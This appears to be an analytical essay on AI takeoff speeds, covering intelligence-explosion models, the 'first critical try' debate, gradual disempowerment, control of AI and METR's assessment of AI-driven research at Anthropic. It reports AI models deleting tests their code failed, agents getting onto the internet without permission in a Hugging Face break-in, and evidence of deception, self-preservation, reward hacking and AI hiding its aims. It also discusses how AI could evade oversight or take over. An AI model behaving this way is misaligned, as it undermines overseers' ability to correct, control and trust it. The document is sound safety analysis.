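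Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the condition from a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β is greater than 0 and allows for ideas getting harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power C, then L = C × A, and the equation becomes:

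dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Growth accelerates if the exponent of A is greater than 1, which happens when λ > β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is greater than 1. The table assumes λ = 1, so β is 0.5 in the fast case and 2 in the slow one.

Estimates of r from past AI progress are mostly above 1. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. In an illustration by Chan and colleagues, the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 0.76 times as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start. This assumes that r stays at its past level and that nothing else slows progress. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited, and they think the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion.

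These models are mostly about how many AI researchers the chips can run, not how clever those researchers are. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and suggests the models may give a lower limit, since AI could also use its research to become more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats returns to efficiency and to capability separately.

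### How long each trip round the loop takes

Taken literally, the r = 2 case in the table would produce infinitely many doublings within 41 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and treats such a result as a sign that some factor outside the model must become dominant before then.

One possible limit on takeoff speed is what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. In the r = 2 case, the sixth doubling would take only about two months. If each new AI still needed a three-month training run, the doublings could not keep speeding up in this way. Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Developers may be able to shorten it, for example by repeatedly improving a model they have already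 trained, but nobody knows how far this can go.

The length of an AI generation also weakens Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, so the difference between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001 soon becomes enormous. If each AI generation took three months, 10,000 generations would take 2,500 years. AI that only just passed the threshold would accelerate slowly. If r were 1.01, each doubling in the simple model would take 99.3% as long as the one before. For a fast explosion, r must be well above 1 or rise quickly.

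Even if the time between generations is fixed, the gains from one model to the next can grow. If researchers get more done during each successive three-month run, each new model will improve on the last by a larger margin. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would prevent society from learning from AI of intermediate power. They would also make it harder to use each generation to align the next. Takeoff might then last long enough to count as slow, yet give people only a few systems to learn from.

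### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's median estimate was that going from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks would take three years, based on the most detailed model at the time of how AI speeds up AI research. Astral Codex Ten explains the gradual takeoff in three stages: early AI speeds up research a little, intermediate AI speeds it up more, and nearly human-level AI does most of it. The early stages therefore take slightly less time than a simple extrapolation would suggest, and the late stages take much less.

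The range around that median is wide. *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff* (niplav, 2024) gives a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 12.5. These figures could partly support both Christiano's view and Yudkowsky's, since progress is continuous but takeoff might be over in ten months.

Effective compute would have to grow about 22-fold a year to reach Davidson's 10,000-fold increase within three years. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year for AI chips, hardware alone would take about ten years. The rest of the growth would have to come from better algorithms and from developers using a larger share of the world's chips for training. The three-year median therefore relies heavily on AI speeding up research before it can do all of the research itself.

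### What could slow the loop

Ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that researchers can find each idea only once, and AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from datasets and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Other fields have needed ever more researchers to keep up the same pace of progress. This obstacle is already part of r, so an r above 1 means growth in the AI workforce outweighs it. But r could fall as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

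Limited computing power might be a more serious obstacle. AI researchers need chips to run their experiments, and a software explosion by definition adds no chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the outcome depends on how easily researchers' effort can replace experiments. If more thinking can easily make up for fewer experiments, the condition above is unchanged. If it cannot, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would already have set one off, which has not happened.

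In the intermediate case, the threshold for r is higher. If labour and computing power contribute equally to research, doubling AI labour is worth only half as much, so r must be greater than 2. All three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are below 2. The comparison is rough, because good estimates of r would require companies to reveal how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

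The evidence on which case applies is mixed. The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether they must. Small experiments may not show what works at full scale, but researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do so.

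Some tasks may resist automation, which would limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI does 90% of research work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, research becomes only ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit is a hundred times. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky asked whether slow journal editors would be enough to hold everything up. Christiano answered that the relevant speed is that of the whole process, including its real bottlenecks, and accepted that the forecast would be wrong if human gatekeepers came to dominate that process. In a 2026 model by Davidson and others, which Chan and colleagues cite, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite such tasks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation.

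Finally, AI has to learn some things from the physical world. It can test a change to a computer program in seconds, but in a biological experiment it has to wait for cells to grow. Improving hardware is slow for similar reasons. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves software from loops in which it improves chip technology or chip production. The chip loops could continue after software can't be improved further, but each round requires people or robots to make and install new equipment, which today takes years.

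### Fast AI and a slow physical world

Because of these obstacles, someone can expect AGI very soon and still expect the physical world to change slowly. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are not very worried about AI hold this view. A decade ago, people who dismissed the risk often thought AGI was more than a century away. Now even some sceptics expect it within five or ten years, but people still disagree about how dangerous it is.

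Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technologies, such as batteries, robots, materials and spacecraft. If, in 2028, AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, the measure is how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, the fields then make in each calendar year.

On the fast view, AI first improves its own software for some months while physical technology hardly changes. The resulting superintelligence then invents in days, weeks or months what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, self-improvement has to include factories and machines as well as software, so it takes years, and physical changes are visible before AI can automate science completely. The slow view still ends in a world that people today would not recognise. Cotra thinks many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. They believe automated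 science would speed up research modestly, or merely keep economic growth at about 2% a year when it would otherwise have fallen.

Cotra thinks this number explains much of the disagreement about policy. Suppose a country has a six-month lead in AI. If weapons technology advances 400 years in each calendar year, the lead is worth 200 years of progress, and the country could probably impose its will on everyone else. If technology advances only two years a year, the lead is worth one year. The case for slowing AI down depends on the same number. A delay of a year or two is valuable if it lets people adjust to the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrives, but someone who expects ordinary progress would see mostly the drawbacks.

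Part of the disagreement may be about what "AGI" means. Cotra notes that people with the shortest timelines often use the term for something fairly modest, which makes their takeoff look longer.

Cotra only suspects this explanation is right and does not test it with a survey. It also doesn't explain the view of Yudkowsky, who expected regulation to keep economic growth ordinary until the end but was more worried than almost anyone. Slow change in the physical world is reassuring only if a dangerous AI would need to change that world before people lost control, and Kokotajlo's point of no return might come before the AI makes such changes.

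Slow physical change could also hold back defences more than attacks. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus copies itself and spreads without help, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one patient at a time.

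## The objection that loss of control matters, not speed

Some critics deny that the speed of takeoff matters to safety. They think people could lose control of AI in a slow takeoff as surely as in a fast one, so a plan built around speed may miss the real danger. Some argue that one failure is enough, because people cannot learn from a disaster they do not survive. Others argue that the last chance to act may pass unnoticed, or that people may give control away without any AI seizing it. Another argument is that what an AI is allowed to do matters more than how clever it is. These arguments rest on different premises, so refuting one may not refute the others.

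### One failure is enough

A well-known version of this argument appears in MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its thesis, as quoted in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. The argument has four premises:

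1. AI systems will at some point be able to defeat humanity if they try. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, calls this ability a decisive strategic advantage and ties the "first critical try" to the moment when AI first has it.
2. If those systems turn against people, people will not get a second attempt.
3. Before that moment, researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to win, since a failed test on a stronger one could kill everyone.
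4. Systems that can win differ from systems that can't, and the differences may stop the methods from working.

Safety methods must therefore work the first time, in conditions where nobody has tried them. None of the premises is about how long AI takes to get from one level to the next. In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky compared the problem to raising a dragon that will become strong enough to burn down the city. Experience with the baby dragon helps only if it carries over to the adult. Even if the dragon takes ten years to grow up instead of a day, or a hundred dragons grow at different rates, the city still has to get through the change from the safe situation to the dangerous one without a serious mistake.

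MIRI expects a mistake partly because an AI with no chance of taking over may behave well for that reason alone. Giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching doesn't show whether they would abuse real power. One commenter imagined a satellite that engineers can test only in "test mode" and launch only in "launch mode", where the two modes run quite different software. Even a perfect series of tests would be little evidence of how the launch would go.

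Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, answers people who think that gradual progress or the ability to make corrections removes the problem. The essay has three main examples:

- NASA could send new software by radio to Viking 1, a lander on Mars. In 1982 an update meant to protect the ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The mistake had destroyed the means of correcting mistakes.
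- NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likeliest explanation is that vapour from its fuel and oxidiser leaked and built up in the pipes, then exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not reproduce eleven months of flight in zero gravity.
- French commanders before the Second World War expected a German army to need at least three days to cross the Ardennes forest, and more probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. The Germans got through fast enough to defeat France. Their advance was continuous, one battalion after another, but France could not learn from the first battalion and rebuild its defences before the next.

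Yudkowsky claims that people would need to learn enough from weak AI to avoid any fatal error with strong AI, and that they understand the inside of an AI far less well than NASA understood space. He does not claim that earlier experience is useless, since NASA's knowledge of physics and of previous probes got Mars Observer almost all the way to Mars.

### How much carries over from weaker systems

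Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but expects researchers to learn a lot before then. Developers can keep training and correcting their systems as ability gradually rises, rather than jumping from very weak AI to very strong AI. If the steps are small enough, the last system that is too weak to win will closely resemble the first that is strong enough. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as when engineers landed astronauts on the Moon after practising in situations that were similar enough but less dangerous.

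Yudkowsky replied to this kind of argument with a rough count. Suppose two dozen relevant things change between the AI that people can safely test and the AI that could kill them. People notice early signs of twelve changes and deliberately recreate another six, but the last six surprise them. Yudkowsky thinks everyone dies if a third of the safety methods fail because of those surprises.

A reader objected that the result depends on how the methods fit together. Suppose there are six, each with an independent one-in-three chance of failing. If all six have to work, the chance of success is about 9%. If only one has to work, as when six separate monitors can each trigger a shutdown, the chance is 99.9%. The second figure is much too high, because the same weakness may defeat several monitors, especially if a clever system is looking for one. Still, the calculation shows that some methods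 could fail without everyone dying.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* similarly proposes that developers concentrate on catching and fixing misaligned models, even if they can't solve alignment. It compares safeguards to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. This plan could fail as the Viking lander did if an AI damages the safeguards themselves.

In the discussion under MIRI's essay, Shlegeris distinguished the level of ability at which AI systems begin to plot against people from the level at which they are capable enough to win. If plotting starts well before AI could win, people can study it in systems too weak to do much harm and see which remedies work. If it starts well after, people will have help from AI that is better than they are at almost everything and is not plotting. The worst case is when the two levels are close together.

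Speed matters here, even though the original argument left it out. AI might take three years to get from one level of ability to another in a slow takeoff and three weeks in a fast one, and only the longer period leaves time to run experiments. Shlegeris pointed out that how close the two levels are depends on the time between them.

Yudkowsky answered that it doesn't matter what people could have noticed in weaker systems if they didn't notice it. Companies also carry on when their methods fail. In 2025, models were deleting tests their code failed, and no company paused work while it looked for a fix. Another commenter warned that a fix for plotting in a very weak system might not work on a much smarter one.

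Another weakness of the small-steps reply is that a smooth rise in ability can cause a sudden change in behaviour, as Yudkowsky argued against Christiano in 2021. Small steps therefore help most with faults that grow gradually and visibly, and much less with aims that an AI has a reason to hide, unless researchers can detect those aims before the AI acts on them.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, the alignment researcher Sam Marks accepted that there will be critical tries, perhaps one at each new level of ability. But Marks thinks that preparation with weaker AI can substantially change the probability of disaster at each one. The value of that preparation depends partly on how long people have with the weaker systems and how similar they are to the stronger ones. Greenblatt described the disagreement as quantitative, and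 noted that the essay's examples do not settle how much experience carries over. They show that careful people sometimes fail on the first attempt, but not how often AI developers would.

Critics also dispute whether the case holds at any speed. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in *More Was Possible*, argued in a comment on a reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems. One critic of MIRI's essay thought a three-year period with roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. Someone who had edited the essay was only 70% confident that most of its points also apply to a slow takeoff.

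MIRI also thinks time matters, and it wants people to delay superintelligence for a long time, possibly for several generations of researchers. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky did not claim that any of the difficulties would be impossible to solve even with a hundred years and unlimited retries. MIRI objects that a slow takeoff would give researchers some extra time but no retries.

### The last chance may pass unnoticed

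The argument that one failure is enough involves a decisive moment, even if nobody recognises it. Kokotajlo's point of no return could pass without such a moment, while shops, elections and stock markets carry on as usual. A takeover that takes years might not look like a takeover until well after it was too late to prevent.

Several things could keep people from noticing a loss of control. Christiano thinks there may be no clear alarm before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment. The products' success may then look like evidence that nothing is wrong. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to make itself either indispensable or undetectable before it acts. It also expects the economy to become more entangled with AI, making a shutdown more disruptive each year. Officials might keep the legal power to order a shutdown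 long after they had become unwilling to use it.

People could lose their influence gradually rather than on a single date, and Kokotajlo accepts that this may already have begun. If the loss is gradual, whether a slow takeoff helps depends on what causes it.

Suppose people's influence over the outcome halves with each new generation of AI. In a slow takeoff where each generation takes a year, ten generations give people the equivalent of about two years at their original influence, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on comes to almost 2. In a fast takeoff where each generation takes a month, they get the equivalent of about two months, a twelfth as much.

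Now suppose that people's influence halves every year regardless of what AI can do, because companies and voters are getting used to depending on it. A one-year takeoff gives people one year at their original influence, and a ten-year takeoff gives them the equivalent of about two, so the nine extra years add only about one. People also have the most influence at the start, when the danger is hardest to see.

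Regulators could also look for the point of no return by regularly testing whether they can still shut down important AI systems, how long it takes and what it costs. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for frontier AI development before they need one. A successful test would show that the switch works, but not that anyone would dare to use it in a crisis.

### Losing control without a takeover

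In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and others describe how people could lose control although no AI ever sets out to take it. As Chin and colleagues summarise the paper, incentives could cause the economy, culture and the state to stop serving human preferences, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The underlying worry is that these institutions serve people partly because they need them:

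- In the economy, companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink and companies have less reason to serve the people who used to earn them. A company that keeps people in charge out of caution may lose customers to one that does not.
- In culture, people produce most news, stories and ideas, and decide which to pass on. If AI produces most of them and chooses what each person sees, the ideas that spread may be those that suit the AI systems, whether or not they do people any good.
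- In the state, governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and this gives citizens some power. A government that raised its money from AI companies and relied on AI officials and soldiers could afford to ignore its citizens.

These changes can reinforce each other, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. People who have lost their wages have less money for political campaigns, and a government that no longer depends on them has less reason to protect their incomes.

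MIRI reaches a similar conclusion about trade with a superintelligence. Some economists' reasoning suggests that even a much more capable party gains by trading with a weaker one, but MIRI answers that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. After that, the horses' fate depended on how much people cared about them.

If this argument is right, a slow takeoff could make people less alarmed. If wages fell from 60% of national income to 10% in two years, the fall would dominate every election. Over 25 years, they would fall by two percentage points a year, and politicians could blame most of that on trade, ageing or the last government. A slow takeoff also gives companies and public services more time to dismiss the staff who know how to do the work without AI.

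*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), describes a related distinction from the International AI Safety Report. In "passive" loss of control, competition and trust in AI lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for people to oversee in practice. In "active" loss of control, AI systems work around human oversight or oppose it.

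One objection, which Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee, is that people never controlled the development of technology and so cannot lose control of it. This may be true of humanity as a whole, which has never agreed on a plan for its economy. But workers who can strike and citizens who can vote out a government have some control, and they could lose some of it. Nyholm objects that control is not always good, since control over other people can be a form of slavery and some kinds of control over AI might be wrong too. This objection concerns how much control people should want, not whether they are likely to lose it.

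An older argument of Christiano's gives reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment would have time to happen. He thinks there is a good chance of an abrupt "coup" by AI systems, and that people tend to replace this possibility with duller stories that suit their view of the world. He estimates that AI might go from working only in research to controlling everything in less than a year. Wages, culture and governments would then have little time to drift before something more sudden happened. Gradual disempowerment is therefore more of a danger in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

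People might also use obedient AI to protect their position. They could tax the companies that own it, share the proceeds and ask AI advisers to warn them when they are losing influence. Kulveit and others recommend similar measures, including ways to measure disempowerment, limits on AI's influence and stronger human influence. But voters would have to adopt such measures while governments still needed voters. A slow takeoff gives them more time to act but less sense of urgency.

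### What an AI is allowed to do

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that governments should worry less about how intelligent an AI is and more about what it knows and what it can do. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, expresses an AI's effect on the world as a sum:

competence = I × K × C + K × C + C

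I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, which here means the actions open to the AI. Each runs from 0 to 1. The first term covers what the AI achieves by discovering things, the second what it achieves with existing knowledge, and the third what it can do through access alone, just as a foolish dictator can do great damage.

Suppose an AI has the highest possible intelligence, I = 1, with K = 0.5 and C = 0.1. Its competence is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2. If its control doubles, its competence doubles to 0.4. If its intelligence instead drops to zero, its competence falls only to 0.15. But Luuk chose a formula in which control multiplies every term, so the importance of control is an assumption of the model, not a result.

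Luuk also asks how much faster a more intelligent AI could make discoveries. In a simulation, an AI looks for improvements by testing one hypothesis at a time, and some hypotheses become available only after it has confirmed others. Intelligence is the probability, β, that the AI picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. Each test takes the same time however intelligent the AI is. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is:

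π(β) = β + (1 − β) × r

The speedup from greater intelligence is the smarter AI's π divided by the other's. If a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, a perfect chooser (β = 1) succeeds every time and an AI with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the speedup is about 5.3. The speedup approaches 10 as useful hypotheses become rarer, so a tenfold advantage in choosing hypotheses gives at most a tenfold speedup, however hard the problem.

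Luuk ran the simulation 100 times for each of five levels of intelligence in six scenarios. The main comparison was between β = 0.9 and β = 0.1, where the limit is nine:

| Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Easy problem, most knowledge already available | The more intelligent AI was 1.8 times as fast |
| The same problem with three useless hypotheses added for each real one | 7.5 times as fast, mainly because the other AI slowed down |
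| Digital work, no authorisation needed | 8.6 times as fast |
| Digital work, ten steps that need authorisation | 2.8 times as fast |
| Physical work, no authorisation needed | 8.9 times as fast |

Requiring authorisation reduces the advantage of a highly intelligent AI because it wastes little time on bad ideas, so waiting for permission takes up a larger share of its total time. Slow experiments also limit even a perfect chooser, which needed 902 units of time for the physical work, where each test took 100 units, and 9.4 for the digital work, where each test took 1. Luuk concludes that where progress requires physical experiments, an explosion of intelligence would lead to only a slow explosion of competence.

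The limit of ten is not very reassuring, because it depends on where people are on the scale, and nobody has measured β for human scientists. If the less intelligent AI has a β of 0.0009, the limit is 1,000, and the more intelligent one was up to 82 times as fast in the simulation. In the model, an AI also cannot use its intelligence to design quicker experiments or run many at once. MIRI expects a superintelligence to plan as carefully as the designers of space probes, who use simulations to avoid expensive tests. It also expects a superintelligence to prefer very small machines or microorganisms, because experiments with them are fast. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation is not a model of real AI systems and that it leaves out competition, the reuse of earlier results and discovery by reasoning alone.

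Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where an AI can test ideas at the speed of a computer. It might find a weakness, gain access and act before anyone can respond. Luuk's answer is to "put physics in the loop", for instance by requiring a physical key or the approval of several people before an important action. The exception is large because AI research is mostly digital, as was the attack on Hugging Face. That attack also shows that intelligence and control are hard to separate, because the agents increased their own control by getting onto the internet without permission.

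Luuk accepts that if every complex system has a flaw and a superintelligence can find it, restrictions will eventually fail and only alignment can help. But Luuk replies that the AI would still have to find the flaw, get the access needed to exploit it and act before people respond. That is a reason to build good barriers, but it means safety depends partly on whether defenders can act faster than the AI.

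### Speed relative to oversight

Recent reviews define control in two ways, and both treat it as something people have to keep doing. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines it as monitoring a system and intervening where necessary, often in a feedback loop. Chin and colleagues define it more broadly, as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. For this, people must be able to set and revise their goals. They also need a working loop in which they observe the situation, decide what to do and act, and enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the parts of their organisation must pursue compatible aims.

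One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay proposed that in all its examples, control fails because a system goes off course faster than its controller can correct it. Viking 1's controllers lost all ability to correct it. Nobody could correct the leak on Mars Observer because nobody detected it. France overestimated its own speed and underestimated Germany's. On this account, a system's speed matters only relative to the speed of its oversight.

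A simple model shows what follows. Suppose that people's oversight is at first strong enough for AI m times as capable as the AI they have. Capability doubles a times a year, and the strength of oversight doubles b times a year. If a is greater than b, then:

years until control fails = log₂(m) ÷ (a − b)

The table uses invented numbers, with m = 2 in every case.

| Case | a | b | Control fails after | Growth in capability by then |
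|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 2 | 1 | 1 year | 4 times |
| Half the speed, oversight improves as before | 1 | 1 | never | no limit |
| Half the speed, oversight also improves half as fast | 1 | 0.5 | 2 years | 4 times |
| Half the speed, oversight gets weaker | 1 | −1 | 6 months | 1.4 times |

Slowing AI down prevents loss of control only if progress on oversight does not slow down with it. If researchers learn to oversee AI mainly by studying the newest models, or with their help, a slower takeoff will also slow that learning, and people will lose control at the same level of capability, only later. Christiano expects AI to speed up alignment research greatly by the time it doubles the pace of AI research. That is a reason to fear a fast takeoff less, but it also means a slow one may help less than people hope.

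The model helps show which parts of the objection hold, even though real capability and oversight do not share a scale and nobody knows the value of m.

A slow takeoff does not remove the first critical try, because some system will still be the first that could take control from people, and they will have to trust methods they have not tested on it. But how likely those methods are to fail depends on what people have learned by then, and so on how fast they learn compared with how fast AI improves. The claim that speed makes no difference holds only for an AI that successfully hides its aims. Watching such an AI behave well for years would teach people almost nothing about those aims, though in that time they might develop a way to read them directly.

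Even in a slow takeoff, people could pass a point of no return without noticing if they lose influence for reasons other than AI's growing ability. For example, a country that has spent five years making its hospitals and banks dependent on one AI system may be unable to switch it off, even if the system has hardly improved. When growing ability causes the loss, slower growth gives people more time to notice.

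The relative-speed reply is weakest against gradual disempowerment, because it assumes that oversight improves or at least does not get worse. Competing companies and governments may have reasons to remove people from decisions, as in the last row of the table, where b = −1. Control would then fail within a year even if capability stopped growing. Slower progress could not prevent that unless people used the time to change the incentives.

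Luuk's argument depends more on speed than its title suggests. A physical key takes the same time to turn no matter how fast an AI thinks, so a physical restriction can hold in any takeoff if people install it in advance. Digital restrictions have to keep up with the AI's attempts to get around them. Luuk also argues that if takeoff is slow enough for people to limit a system's intelligence, it is slow enough for them to limit its knowledge and control. This is advice about which kind of oversight to build, and it works best if people have time to build it.

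### What evidence there is

Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence for active loss of control by reviewing 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it. They judged whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, how much of the property it covered and whether its results would apply outside the experiment. Overall, they rated loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event.

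Strategic deception has the broadest support, with several independent demonstrations, though some models may only have been following patterns in artificial prompts. Support for reward hacking, self-preservation, persuasion, agency and the pursuit of unintended goals is also weak but positive. The evidence on whether AI can copy itself without help is mixed. The evidence for situational awareness, meaning an AI's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, is slightly negative. That matters to the argument about the first critical try, because an AI can wait for a real opportunity only if it can recognise one.

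The studies cover systems available up to the middle of 2025, so the verdict is weak evidence about today's models. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results. The Hugging Face break-in has since provided a case outside an artificial setting. The review uses a scale from Stix and others to classify loss of control: a deviation causes little harm and people can soon stop it, "bounded" loss of control causes severe harm that people can still stop, and "strict" loss of control causes severe harm that is very hard to stop. The break-in was not strict, because people cut off the agents' access and repaired the damage.

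The review deliberately leaves out passive loss of control, so it does not test gradual disempowerment. Evidence on that would have to come from wages, government decisions and the use of AI in institutions, and it would be hard to separate from ordinary economic change. Chin and colleagues argue that people can already lose some control through AI far below superintelligence, but they offer a framework for describing such losses and do not measure them.

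More research may not close the gap for active loss of control either. None of the 19 studies gives strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use, and Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to provide such grounds for the most dangerous properties. Someone would have to give an AI the chance to take over to find out for certain whether it would.

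## How much AI is speeding up AI research

The faster AI improves, the less people can learn from weaker AI before stronger AI replaces it, and AI companies now report that their own models are speeding up that improvement. If each speedup leads to a larger one, a fast takeoff may be close. Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from the companies. In August 2026, Anthropic let outside investigators from METR study its internal records.

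### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the result on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its investigators, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The investigators did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

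METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure, and would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that recent unreleased models raised this estimate from about 1.7. From the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

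The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the scores, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own scores may be the better guide.

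METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current speedup, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The investigators found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed evidence includes the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speedup. Readers can examine the benchmark trend, but not the evidence on why it changed or whether it will continue. METR says that much of the removed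 evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

Anthropic's estimates had been rising. In April it said that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace of progress. In August it told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the August document was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR used one of the indicators in that version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

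The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

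Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the hidden evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. AI capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve only the algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
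2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important, and that researchers have no more computing power for experiments than they would have had anyway. The pace of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so a pace 2 to 3 times as fast needs 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI must add more and more labour just to keep progress at the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the labour speedup is now about 10.

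The first step can be written as an equation. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from growth in training compute, p the new overall pace and a the new pace of algorithmic progress, both as multiples of the old pace. Then:

p = s + (1 − s) × a

For p = 2, a is 2.5 if training compute accounted for a third of earlier progress, and 3 if it accounted for half. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour needed is a².

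Cotra compares a tenfold speedup of this kind to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Such a speedup differs from hiring ten times as many people, who would duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold speedup, which is close to Cotra's figure.

Small differences in the overall pace correspond to large differences in labour. The table applies the same two equations to METR's range, with s between a third and a half. It assumes that AI caused the whole speedup and leaves out the third step.

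| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
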